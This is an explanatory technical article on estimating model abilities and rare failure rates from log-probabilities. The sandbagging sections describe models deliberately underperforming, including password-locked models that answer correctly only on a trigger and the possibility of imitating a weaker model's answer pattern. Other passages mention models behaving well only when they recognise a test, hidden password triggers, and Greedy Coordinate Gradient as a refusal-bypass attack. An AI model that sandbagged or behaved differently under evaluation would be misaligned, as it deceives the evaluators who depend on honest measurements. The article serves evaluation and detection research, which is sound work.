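The probability of a refusal phrase is less useful for learning why a model refuses. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that refusals from lack of knowledge and refusals on safety grounds share an internal commitment to decline, which then takes a different form for each type. The study found these differences in the models' internal representations. Applying the analysis to closed models would require reliable signs of each type in the output, which the study left to future work.

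Sandbagging is harder to detect, because a model that has learned to hide an answer gives that answer a low probability. One idea comes from tests for faked memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test will score at about chance, so a score well below chance suggests that the test-taker knows the answers and is avoiding them.

Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried this on three small models by telling them to underperform on questions with ten options. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance, and the lowest accuracy was 15.6%. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, chose option E or F more than half the time, wherever the correct answer was. When told to pick the least likely answer instead, the two models that had largely ignored the first instruction scored as low as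 2% to 3% in some subjects. They could avoid correct answers, but telling them to underperform did not make them do so.

Cacioli recorded only the chosen letters. The probabilities of the other nine options might have revealed more, for example if the correct one consistently came second. He suggests looking for unusual patterns in answer positions, but a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), acknowledges that a sophisticated enough model could imitate both the accuracy and the answer pattern of a weaker one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of how well auditors can detect models trained to underperform, did not test methods based on model uncertainty. It also warns that in a real audit, sandbagging would be hard to tell apart from a test that failed to bring out the model's ability.

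*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) studied models trained to answer correctly only when the prompt contains a password. Prefilling, which means supplying the beginning of the reply, partly recovered the hidden ability without the password. The keyword measure also prefills the reply, so it may detect some abilities that the probability of a whole answer misses. Because the recovery was only partial, a low keyword probability doesn't rule out sandbagging.

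Other methods change the model's internal activations. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) recovers hidden abilities using about 40 pairs of activations, recorded when the model was answering honestly and when it was sandbagging. An evaluator would need access to the activations and a way to make the model answer honestly at least some of the time, and log-probabilities alone provide neither.

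## Estimating how often rare inputs trigger an output

When a model always writes its most likely token, a failure is rare only if few inputs cause it. To measure this risk, an evaluator chooses a distribution of inputs and estimates what fraction of them trigger a given output.

Wu and Hilton studied the simplest case, in which the output is a single target token $t$. If $z_i(x)$ is the logit of token $i$ after input $x$, and $D$ is the distribution of inputs, the trigger rate is

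$$r = \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[z_t(x) > z_i(x) \text{ for all } i \neq t\right]$$

A token's log-probability after one input does not determine its trigger rate. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.3 after every input, but some other token always has 0.4. A is never the most likely token, so its trigger rate is zero. Token B has a probability of $10^{-12}$ after almost every input and 0.9 after one input in a million, so its trigger rate is one in a million. Scoring both tokens after a typical input, or averaging their probabilities over many inputs, would wrongly rank A above B.

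Wu and Hilton are concerned, among other things, about a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. An evaluator could choose a distribution broad enough to give every realistic input some probability, then estimate whether the model would ever do something catastrophic on inputs drawn from it.

### Searching for triggering inputs

Two of Wu and Hilton's four methods apply importance sampling to inputs instead of replies. If $p$ is the original distribution, $q$ is a new one that favours triggering inputs, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a triggering input and 0 for any other, then

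$$r = \sum_x p(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)$$

The evaluator averages the weights $p(x)/q(x)$ of inputs drawn from $q$, counting those that don't trigger the output as zero.

For example, suppose the target token is the most likely output only when the input ends with two particular tokens, each of which has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The trigger rate is one in a million. If the new distribution draws each of these tokens half the time, a quarter of the inputs will trigger the output. Each triggering input has a weight of $(0.001/0.5)^2 = 0.000004$, so the average is 0.000001, which matches the true rate. With 100 inputs, the standard error is about 17% of the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 33 million inputs to be as precise.

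If a second pair of tokens also triggers the output, the new distribution will almost never produce that pair. The estimate is still right on average, because the rare draws that contain the pair get a very large weight. But most runs will miss the pair, and their estimates will be too low.

The two search methods differ in how they build the new distribution. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target logit, and gives higher probability to the tokens that would raise it more. It draws 256 inputs, updates its estimates, and repeats this 256 times. Because it chooses the token at each position independently, it can't represent a trigger such as "the last two tokens are the same".

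Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can, because it scores whole inputs:

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{z_t(x)/T}$$

A higher target logit makes an input more likely, and the constant $T$ controls how much. Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so the method takes a random walk. At each step it uses the gradient to propose replacing one token, then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to $q$ in the long run. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an automated attack that searches for prompts to get past a model's refusals. They point out that any such attack can be turned into an estimator if the evaluator can calculate the weights.

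### Extrapolating from ordinary inputs

Sometimes triggering inputs exist but no search will find them. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code designed to be impossible to reverse. Searching for an input that produces a given hash is hopeless, but treating the hash as a random number gives a probability of $2^{-256}$ for that output. Their other two methods also estimate the trigger rate without finding a trigger.

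The simpler method, Gaussian Logit Difference, measures the gap between the target logit and the highest logit on ordinary inputs. The target token has the highest logit when this gap is zero. If the gap averages −12 with a standard deviation of 2.5, zero is 4.8 standard deviations away, and a normal distribution gives a trigger rate of about $8 \times 10^{-7}$. With a standard deviation of 2.4, the rate is about $3 \times 10^{-7}$. The estimate is sensitive to small errors, and real gaps may not follow a normal distribution so far from the average.

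Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the model's final activations, the numbers from which the model computes the logits. QLD splits each input's activations into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and the other containing everything else. It then combines the first part from each input with the second part from every input.

Suppose the model outputs the target token when an input's two parts add up to more than 12, and three inputs have parts (6, 1), (2, 7) and (3, 2). None of them triggers the output. But pairing each first part with each second part gives nine combinations, and one of them, 6 + 7 = 13, is above 12, so the estimate is 1/9. With 65,536 inputs, there are about 4.3 billion combinations, but sorting the parts lets us count the ones that trigger the output without checking each one.

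QLD assumes that the two parts are independent, so its estimate will be too high if high values of the first part never occur together with high values of the second. It saves samples only when both parts affect the outcome. For a trigger rate of $10^{-8}$, about 10,000 inputs are enough if the parts contribute equally, but if one part alone determines the outcome, QLD needs about 100 million, as many as ordinary sampling.

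### Results on small transformers

Wu and Hilton tested the methods on transformer language models with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, English words and Python code ending in a colon. The inputs were 21 to 34 tokens long, and each token was independent of the others.

To measure the true trigger rates, they ran each model on $2^{32}$ inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. They then chose up to 256 target tokens per distribution with rates between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each method could use roughly $2^{16}$ model calls (65,536). In that many calls, ordinary sampling would produce even the most common of these tokens less than once on average.

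They measured error with a version of the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true rate $r$ to the estimate $\hat r$:

$$\frac{r}{\hat r} - \ln\frac{r}{\hat r} - 1$$

The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions. The first row is the lowest loss possible when every token is given the same estimate, which stands in for ordinary sampling.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
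|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The search methods did best, but none of the methods gave precise estimates. A method would get a loss of 1.48 if every estimate were about 11 times too high or about 4 times too low. ITGIS was less accurate on models with more layers, probably because larger models depend more on interactions between tokens. QLD improved with more samples but levelled off at a higher loss than the search methods, which suggests that its independence assumption was the main problem.

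Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation because a developer could train a model to lower its estimated failure rate. With importance sampling, such training amounts to training on the failures that a search has found, which developers already do. Extrapolation might also reduce failures that nobody has found.

### Scoring an estimate of zero

These results overstate how well the search methods work. The methods often find no trigger and return an estimate of zero, which makes the loss infinite. Wu and Hilton avoided this by replacing each estimate $x$ with $ax^c + b$, choosing the constants that gave the lowest loss against the true rates. They scored each token with constants fitted to the other tokens, but an evaluator who doesn't know any true rates can't make this correction.

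Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that stays finite at zero:

$$r^{\alpha-2}\int_r^{\hat r} (t-r)(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents an infinite penalty. The factor in front makes the penalty for a tenfold error about the same whether the true rate is $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-9}$. The constant $\alpha$ sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. At $\alpha = 1.5$, estimates that are ten times too high and ten times too low get about the same penalty, and at higher values underestimates get the larger one. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, the score equals Wu and Hilton's loss. For any of these settings, the true rate gets the lowest penalty, so this is a proper scoring rule.

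For a true rate of $10^{-7}$ and the values of $\varepsilon$ that Parulekar and Liu used, the penalties are:

| Estimate | $\alpha = 1.5$ | $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 100 times too high | 16 | 3.6 |
| 100 times too low | 16 | 94 |
| Zero | About 330 | About 300,000 |

The penalty for zero depends heavily on $\varepsilon$, so the score of a method that often returns zero partly reflects an arbitrary choice of $\varepsilon$. Yang and colleagues use a measure that is easier to interpret, the number of orders of magnitude within which 95% of repeated estimates fall. Their method, with 128 samples per estimate after training, averaged 1.2 on this measure over events rarer than $10^{-7}$ in GPT-2's replies.

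### Multilevel splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu also propose a new estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. GA-AMLS starts with 2,000 sets of final activations from ordinary inputs and scores each by how close the target logit is to the highest other logit. It keeps the best 40%, replaces the rest with copies of those, and moves each copy by small random steps that keep its score from falling below the current cut-off. It then raises the cut-off and repeats until the target token has the highest logit. If this takes 20 rounds and each round keeps 40%, the estimated probability is $0.4^{20}$, or about $10^{-8}$.

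The random steps require a model of which activations are plausible. Parulekar and Liu use a bell-shaped distribution with heavier tails than the normal distribution, and this choice can greatly affect the estimates. For 12 target tokens on hexadecimal inputs, 11 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low with a normal distribution, but only one was with the heavier-tailed distribution. The method may also count activations that no real input would produce.

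They reran Wu and Hilton's test without adjusting the estimates:

| Method | One layer, $\alpha = 1.5$ | Four layers, $\alpha = 1.5$ | One layer, $\alpha = 2$ | Four layers, $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 28 | 670 | 4,500 |
| QLD | 67 | 47 | 8 | 860 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 707 | 84,000 | 540,000 |
| MHIS | 456 | 380 | 310,000 | 280,000 |

GA-AMLS did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, although it roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD did best when underestimates were penalized more, because it tends to overestimate. An evaluator checking for a catastrophic failure might therefore prefer QLD, while one deciding which of many possible failures to investigate might prefer GA-AMLS. Multiplying GA-AMLS's estimates by a safety factor would be a poor substitute for QLD, because a factor large enough to correct the worst underestimates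 would make most of the other estimates far too high.

The search methods fell from best to worst, mainly because their estimates of zero now counted in full. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug that had made QLD look worse in the original test. Their ranking probably underrates the search methods, since a sensible evaluator who found no trigger would not report a rate of exactly zero.

The advantage of GA-AMLS over QLD is also less certain than it appears in the table. At a true rate of $10^{-9}$, 4.3 billion inputs produce only about four triggers, so the measured rate used as ground truth has a standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed tokens with fewer than 20 triggers, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD at $\alpha = 1.5$.

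One GA-AMLS estimate also takes over 100 times as much computation as 65,536 ordinary model calls, by the paper's count of arithmetic operations. Estimating 256 target tokens would therefore take as much computation as running the model on about two billion ordinary inputs, nearly half the number used to establish the true rates for all tokens at once. GA-AMLS would compare more favourably in a large model, because it repeats only the last step of the model's calculation.

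### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Developers often have a version of a model with less safety training, in which harmful replies are common. Pernice and Aranguri use such a version to estimate the failure rate of the safer model in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026). They mix the logits of the two models before drawing each token:

$$z = \beta\, z_{\text{original}} + (1-\beta)\, z_{\text{less safe}}$$

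The estimate for the original model comes from measuring how often the mixture complies with a harmful request at several values of $\beta$, fitting a straight line to the logarithm of that rate, and extending the line to $\beta = 1$, where the mixture is the original model. If the mixture complies 10% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$ and 1% at 0.7, the estimate is about 0.03%, or one reply in 3,200.

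Pernice and Aranguri tested this on Qwen 3 4B and a version with the internal direction responsible for refusals removed. They took harmful requests that the original model refused in all 100 tries, and checked how well the method separated those the model would answer at least once in 100,000 tries from those it would not. Using up to 30 times fewer replies, the method did as well as ordinary sampling, and it beat importance sampling.

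This test shows that the method ranks requests well by risk, but not that its estimated rates are accurate. The estimates rely on a straight line, which is an observed pattern. For one exact reply, the logarithm of the probability can only curve downwards as $\beta$ rises, so a straight line would overestimate the probability. When many different replies count as harmful, the curve can bend either way.

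The prompts in this test were fixed, so the rare events were replies rather than inputs. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying the method to any pass-or-fail test, which could include one that draws a new prompt each time. The method would then estimate a failure rate across inputs, but they have not tried this.

### What log-probabilities alone make possible

The methods require very different access to the model:

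| Method | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | The model's output |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | Log-probabilities of the target token and its strongest competitor |
| ITGIS and MHIS | The target logit and gradients through the whole model |
| QLD and GA-AMLS | Final activations and the weights that turn them into logits |
| Mixing two models | Log-probabilities of every token, from both models |

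Log-probabilities are enough for the Gaussian method because the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. But that method was the weakest of Wu and Hilton's, barely better than giving every token the same estimate. Log-probabilities are also enough for mixing two models, if the developer provides a less safe version of the model.

An evaluator without gradients could still run a random walk like the one in MHIS by proposing replacement tokens at random. The evaluator could use the log-probability of the target token to see which changes help, and already knows the probabilities of the inputs. Wu and Hilton did not test this version, and it would probably need many more model calls.

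### From toy models to large ones

Of the four original methods, only MHIS was more accurate on the four-layer model than on the one-layer model, which is slight evidence that it would work on much larger models. Parulekar and Liu say that nobody has tested whether their results hold at modern scale. Testing this would be extremely expensive, because establishing the true rates would require running a large model billions of times.

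Importance sampling does work on larger models when the prompt is fixed and the reply is random. Angell and colleagues estimated probabilities of around $10^{-4}$ with 500 samples per prompt, using instruction-tuned models such as Llama-3.1-8B. In one of their techniques, the altered, less safe model writes only the first part of a reply and the original model writes the rest. The later tokens then have the same probability under both distributions, so they do not affect the importance weights, which keeps those weights from varying too much in long replies. Angell and colleagues suggest that future versions might need only logits and the ability to write the start of a reply, instead of the model's weights.

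Importance sampling is also hard to apply to realistic inputs because it needs the probability of each input, which is easy to calculate for independent random tokens but unknown for prompts from real users. Wu and Hilton suggest generating the inputs with a second language model, since its log-probabilities would supply the missing values. The usefulness of the estimate would then depend on how closely the generated prompts resemble real ones.

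A single forbidden token is also an unrealistic target, because a developer could block it. The failures that worry developers usually involve long replies or a series of actions. Wu and Hilton point out that a second model could judge a whole reply and answer yes or no, so that a single token would represent a complex failure. But estimates based on gradients or final activations would then have to account for both models and all the text passed between them.

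Deliberately hidden behaviour may be the hardest case. For example, a model might misbehave only when the input contains a 20-character password. Gradients don't help a search find the password if partly correct passwords leave the target logit unchanged. Extrapolating from ordinary inputs also fails if they don't affect the part of the model that recognises the password, because the logits and activations they produce contain no sign of it. The SHA-256 example avoids this problem only because the evaluator already knows how the model works.

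## Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write a passage of reasoning before they answer, often thousands of tokens long. If an evaluator puts the reference answer directly after the question and reads its probability, she measures how well the model answers without reasoning, which can badly understate its ability. A model that has to answer 47 × 86 immediately will spread its probability over many plausible four-digit numbers. If it first writes that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, the answer 4,042 becomes nearly certain.

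In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) took two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, and trained one version of each to answer mathematics questions directly and another to reason first. On the MATH benchmark, Llama's sampled answers were right 10% of the time without reasoning and 41% with it, while Qwen's were right 12% and 55% of the time. The two versions of each model also had different training, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

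The probability that a reasoning model gives an answer immediately is too low to be a useful lower bound on how often it gives that answer. These models almost never start a reply with the answer, so the string probability of the bare answer is close to zero. If the model is forced to skip its reasoning, the probability of the answer is no longer a lower bound for the model's normal behavior.

### Averaging over reasoning texts

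Let $z$ be a complete reasoning text, up to the point where the answer begins, and let $a^*$ be the reference answer. If only one answer string counts as correct, the success probability is

$$P(\text{success} \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, P(a^* \mid x, z)$$

This is the average probability of the answer, with each reasoning text weighted by how often the model writes it. There are far too many possible texts to add up, but the model can supply a random sample of them. The evaluator lets the model reason $m$ times, stops it each time just before the answer, appends the reference answer and reads its probability. The estimate is the average of the readings:

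$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} P(a^* \mid x, z_i)$$

Each log-probability reading takes one pass through the model, which uses little compute compared with generating the reasoning. The method requires an interface that can score a supplied answer after the model's own reasoning.

The text must be split carefully between the reasoning and the answer. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) had their models put the answer inside a pair of tags. The last character of the opening tag can combine into a token with the text after it, so swapping in a different answer may change the tokens before the answer. They therefore ended the reasoning one character earlier. Training became unstable when they split the text at the full tag instead.

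Like any estimate based on a single reference string, this one is only a lower bound if the model could write the answer another way, such as 1.6 instead of 8/5. Specifying the answer format in the prompt helps.

Evaluators should average the probabilities, not their logarithms. Suppose one reasoning text gives the answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.0001. The average is 0.45. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.0095, about 47 times too low. Taking the logarithm after averaging still gives an underestimate on average, though a smaller one, and the underestimate shrinks with more reasoning texts. Kwiatkowski and colleagues report that, for a Qwen model trained to give correct answers, the average log-probability per answer token was −3.55 with one reasoning text per question and −2.38 with 32.

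### Why reading is never noisier than grading

The usual alternative is to let the model finish its reply and grade the answer as 1 or 0. Let $G$ be the grade and $p_z$ the probability of the correct answer after reasoning text $z$. The law of total variance splits the variance of one grade into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(G) = \underbrace{E[p_z(1-p_z)]}_{\text{drawing the answer}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}(p_z)}_{\text{drawing the reasoning}}$$

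Reading the probability removes the variance from sampling the answer and leaves only $\text{Var}(p_z)$. For the same number of reasoning texts, reading is therefore never noisier than grading one sampled answer per text, provided both methods accept the same answers. The two are equally noisy only if every $p_z$ is 0 or 1, because the reasoning then determines whether the answer is correct.

Statisticians call this kind of improvement Rao–Blackwellisation. Zhou and colleagues prove the corresponding result for training, where the quantity to estimate is the direction in which to adjust the model. They believe this is why their method learned in fewer steps than one that graded sampled answers.

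Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies the same law to the average score on a test. In his example, the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With one graded answer per question, differences between questions contribute 1/12 to the variance of a score, and the random draw of the answer contributes 1/6. If the answer is a single token, the evaluator can use the probability of the correct token as the score, which removes the 1/6 and cuts the variance by two thirds. Averaging two sampled answers per question cuts it by a third, and averaging six cuts it by five ninths.

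Miller recommends token probabilities only for tests without chain-of-thought reasoning. For tests with reasoning, he advises sampling several replies per question and averaging their grades. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of his paper, describes answers that follow reasoning as "path dependent". A compromise between his two recommendations is to sample the reasoning several times and read the answer's probability after each sample. This removes the part of the 1/6 that comes from sampling the answer, but the part from sampling the reasoning remains.

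Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. At temperature 0, repeated runs agree perfectly because the model always writes the same reasoning. But on a true-or-false question answered in one token, a 0.4 chance of success becomes 0 and a 0.6 chance becomes 1. In his example, this triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

### Two abilities with the same success rate

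How much an evaluator gains from reading probabilities depends on how the model's chance of answering correctly is spread across its possible reasoning texts. Suppose two models each answer a question correctly 0.1% of the time, and the evaluator can sample only 20 reasoning texts from each.

The first model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.001 after every reasoning text. The average of the 20 readings is therefore exactly right, and a single reading would have been enough. Grading 20 sampled answers instead would give a score of zero with probability $0.999^{20}$, or 98%.

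For the second model, one reasoning text in 1,000 leads to the correct answer with near certainty, and after the rest, its probability is close to zero. The chance that none of the 20 texts leads to the correct answer is again about 98%. Reading probabilities will therefore probably miss the ability, just as grading does. In the other 2% of cases, the estimate will be about 5%, which is 50 times too high.

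The table adds an intermediate model, for which one text in ten gives the answer a probability of 0.01 and the others give it zero:

| | Every text gives 0.001 | One text in ten gives 0.01 | One text in 1,000 gives nearly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that grading finds no success | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Chance that reading finds nothing | 0% | 12% | 98% |
| Standard error of grading, relative to the true rate | 7 times | 7 times | 7 times |
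| Standard error of reading, relative to the true rate | 0 | 0.7 times | 7 times |

An evaluator who gets 20 tiny readings can't tell which kind of model she has. If they are all close to $10^{-6}$, the estimate looks precise, because the usual error bar depends on how much the readings differ. Bowyer and colleagues point out the same weakness in tests where every attempt fails. A rare good reasoning text that wasn't sampled would not have affected the readings. If none of the 20 sampled texts is good, she can conclude with 95% confidence only that good texts make up less than 14% of the total. The success probability could therefore be almost 14%, the same limit that 20 failed answers would give.

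To lower that limit, evaluators need to sample more reasoning texts or search for the rare good ones with a method such as weighted ensemble sampling, which researchers have tried on harmful replies.

### Answer likelihood as a reward

Much of the evidence on how well these log-probabilities track correctness comes from research on training reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many replies, and training makes the high-reward ones more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so a program or a second model must check the answers. Several methods published in 2025 instead use the likelihood of a reference answer after the sampled reasoning as the reward.

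In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared this reward, the likelihood of the reference answer, with human judgements. They sampled eight replies per question from a public reasoning model, and annotators marked each reply right or wrong. They kept 50 general and 50 mathematics questions that had both right and wrong replies. They then measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct reply scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On general questions, a rule-based checker had an AUC of 0.61 and a model trained to check answers had 0.69. On mathematics, they had 0.95 and 0.92. The reward did at least 20% better than the trained checker on general questions and at least 2% better on mathematics.

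These results held even when the likelihood came from a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, which could hardly have solved many of the questions itself. It probably did well because finished reasoning usually states or strongly implies its conclusion, so the scorer only has to match the reference answer to that conclusion. The likelihood is therefore a good check on a finished reply, but it gives little evidence about abilities that none of the sampled replies showed.

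The reward in this comparison was the average probability of the answer's tokens, which is also not a probability of success. Yu and colleagues averaged the probabilities instead of multiplying them because one unlikely token can dominate the product. In their example, three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but raises the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. However, the average can be high for a wrong answer. If three words of "The answer is 42" are nearly certain and "42" has a probability of zero, the average is about 0.75.

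They subtracted the score that the same answer gets without reasoning, to correct for words that are easy to guess. Leaving out this step lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on TheoremQA, a set of questions on applying scientific theorems. Replacing the average with the likelihood of the whole answer lowered it by 21.9 points.

That second result depends on the kind of answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found almost no difference between the two rewards on short mathematics answers when the model gave its most likely answer. When it sampled its answers, training on the probability of the whole answer worked better. Zhou and colleagues also used the whole answer's probability, in a method called VeriFree, but kept only training questions with answers shorter than seven tokens. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 65.9% when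 a second model checked the answers during training. Their smallest model scored 46.9% with VeriFree and 47.0% with the checker.

They also trained a model with sets of equivalent answers instead of one reference string per question, but this helped only slightly. A single string therefore seems to be enough for training. It may not be enough for estimating the success probability, because the estimate has to be accurate, while training only has to reward better reasoning more than worse reasoning.

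During training of the 8-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the reference answer had a correlation of 0.82 with accuracy on MMLU-Pro. This is weaker support than it seems, because on a multiple-choice test the average probability of the correct letter is the same quantity as the success rate of sampled answers. The two should therefore agree if the evaluator measures both on the same questions. Both also tend to rise as training continues.

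### Better answers with a lower average log-probability

A model can become much more accurate while the average log-probability of the reference answers falls. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on a set of mathematics questions called DeepScaleR with several different objectives. The last column averages over answers and, for the reasoning models, estimates each answer's probability from 32 reasoning texts:

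| What training rewarded | Most likely answer correct | Sampled answer correct | Log-probability per answer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct sampled answer | 38.3% | 38.6% | −2.38 |
| Probability of the reference answer | 38.7% | 36.8% | −1.68 |
| Log-probability of the reference answer | 37.9% | 25.8% | −0.56 |
| Reference answer without reasoning | 11.5% | 6.5% | −0.76 |

The model that answers without reasoning has a much better average log-probability than the one trained for correct answers, but its sampled answers are right only a sixth as often. The logarithm heavily penalises confident mistakes. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 on one question and $10^{-6}$ on another, its success rate is about 50% and its average log-probability is −6.9. A model that gives both correct answers a probability of 0.1 has a success rate of 10% and an average log-probability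 of −2.3. An evaluator who wants to know how often a model succeeds should therefore average the probabilities over questions, as well as the log-probabilities.

The table also suggests how much of the randomness lies in the reasoning and how much in the final answer. The model trained on correct answers scored almost the same whether its answer was sampled or was the most likely one, as expected if the answer was nearly certain once the reasoning was written. Reading the answer's probability would then be hardly better than grading a sampled answer. The model trained on log-probabilities did much worse with sampled answers, so it must often have left substantial probability on answers other than the most likely one, and reading probabilities would help more. Developers commonly train reasoning models on correctness, so the unfavourable case, in which a few reasoning texts carry nearly all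 the success probability, may be more common. However, these models succeeded on a quarter or more of the questions, and success may be spread differently where it is very rare.

Long answers cause a different problem. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also trained models on mathematical proofs, using the probability of one reference proof as the reward. The models learned almost nothing, because that probability was practically zero whatever reasoning they wrote first.

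Training on the log-probability made the reference proofs more likely, but the models stopped reasoning. Llama's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, and the proofs were no more likely than under a model trained to write them directly. Even before this training, longer reasoning tended to go with a lower log-probability for the reference proof. The cause is unclear. One possibility the paper raises is that a long answer lets the model reason internally while it writes. Another is that the models need longer training, since Tang and colleagues (2025) eventually beat direct training in a similar experiment with about ten times as much training. As with any reference text, a lower probability after reasoning may only mean that the model would write a different valid proof.

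### The likelihood of reference reasoning

Small models rarely write good reasoning, so an evaluator can also supply it. The probability of one complete reasoning text and its answer is still a lower bound on the success probability, but the text is usually so long that this bound is too small to be useful. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a search for a score that tracks the performance of larger models.

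rBridge takes reasoning written by a strong model and measures each token's negative log-probability under a small model. It multiplies each value by a weight based on the probability the strong model gave that token, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The weights are meant to emphasise steps that matter for the solution, such as taking a sum modulo 9, over numbering and line breaks. When the two models divide text into tokens differently, the method spreads the strong model's probabilities over letters and averages them within each of the small model's tokens.

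The choice of reference text mattered a great deal. Across five benchmarks, the strong model's reasoning had an average negative log-probability 74.7% lower than the benchmarks' own reference answers. Koh and colleagues argue that ordinary prose is closer to what a small model has seen in training, so its likelihood gives a clearer signal. Stock phrases such as "Final Answer:" made the predictions worse.

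They tested rBridge on models with 1 billion parameters, saved at 15 points in training, and used the scores to predict the accuracy of models with 13 and 32 billion parameters trained on the same amount of text. On the MATH500 benchmark, the small model's accuracy fell as training went on. With rBridge, the average error over the benchmarks was between 1.3 and 1.5 percentage points. The test points were randomly held-out stages of the same training runs, so most of the predictions filled gaps between known results. The results don't show that rBridge could forecast an ability before any large model had it.

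rBridge also ranked the 25 *DataDecide* text collections well using models with fewer than 100 million parameters. It identified the better of two collections 80.8% of the time and needed at least 100 times less compute than other measures to reach the same accuracy. But the target was the performance of 1.2-billion-parameter models on two multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. Koh and colleagues left out harder reasoning benchmarks because these models' scores on them were too noisy.

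The weighted likelihood did badly when Patel and colleagues used it to compare finished reasoning models from different families. Its correlation averaged 0.33, ranging from 0.13 on a mathematics competition to 0.55 on graduate-level questions. The small models in Koh and colleagues' experiments shared an architecture and differed mainly in what text they were trained on or how much of it, whereas reasoning models from different developers have also learned different styles of reasoning.

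Other statistics computed from the same reference reasoning were less sensitive to this. When Patel and colleagues chose one statistic using some of the benchmarks and tested it on the others, the average correlation was 0.54, and a combination of three statistics reached 0.78. The statistic they selected most often was how frequently the model gave the reference token the highest probability, with extra weight on rare tokens. Unlike rBridge, these statistics don't need the strong model's probabilities, so the reasoning can come from a human expert or from a model whose provider reveals only its text.

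## What evaluators lose when an API hides log-probabilities

Most of the log-probability experiments described so far used models with public weights or access that only a developer has. Everyone else reaches a closed model through an API (application programming interface), which takes a prompt and returns a reply. The provider decides whether the API also returns log-probabilities, and for which tokens. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, measured the probability of whole harmful sentences under Claude models. An outside evaluator can't repeat that measurement through the public Claude API because it doesn't return log-probabilities.

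### Four kinds of interface

| Interface | What it returns | What an evaluator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Full logits | A score for every token in the vocabulary, at every position | Calculate a text's probability at any temperature or cut-off, search for likely correct answers, mix two models |
| Scoring a supplied text | The probability of each token in a text that the evaluator provides | Measure the string probability of any reference answer in one pass |
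| Top-k log-probabilities | The k most likely tokens at each position of the model's own reply | Measure answers that are one token long, look for signs of error in a reply |
| Text only | The reply | Count successes |

Scoring a supplied text is enough to find the string probability at the model's normal temperature. But it doesn't show the competing tokens, so the evaluator can't work out the probability at another temperature or tell whether a top-40 cut-off would remove a token in the answer. Cooper and colleagues' search for near-verbatim copies also needs the competing tokens, because it extends each partial text with its 40 most likely next tokens.

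NVIDIA's *Log-Probability Evaluation*, a guide to the company's testing software, describes how the software scores a possible answer. It sends the question and answer as one text, then adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. This requires a completions endpoint, an interface that continues whatever text it receives. A chat endpoint won't work because it formats the text as a conversation and typically returns log-probabilities only for the reply. The evaluator also needs the model's tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, to find where the answer begins.

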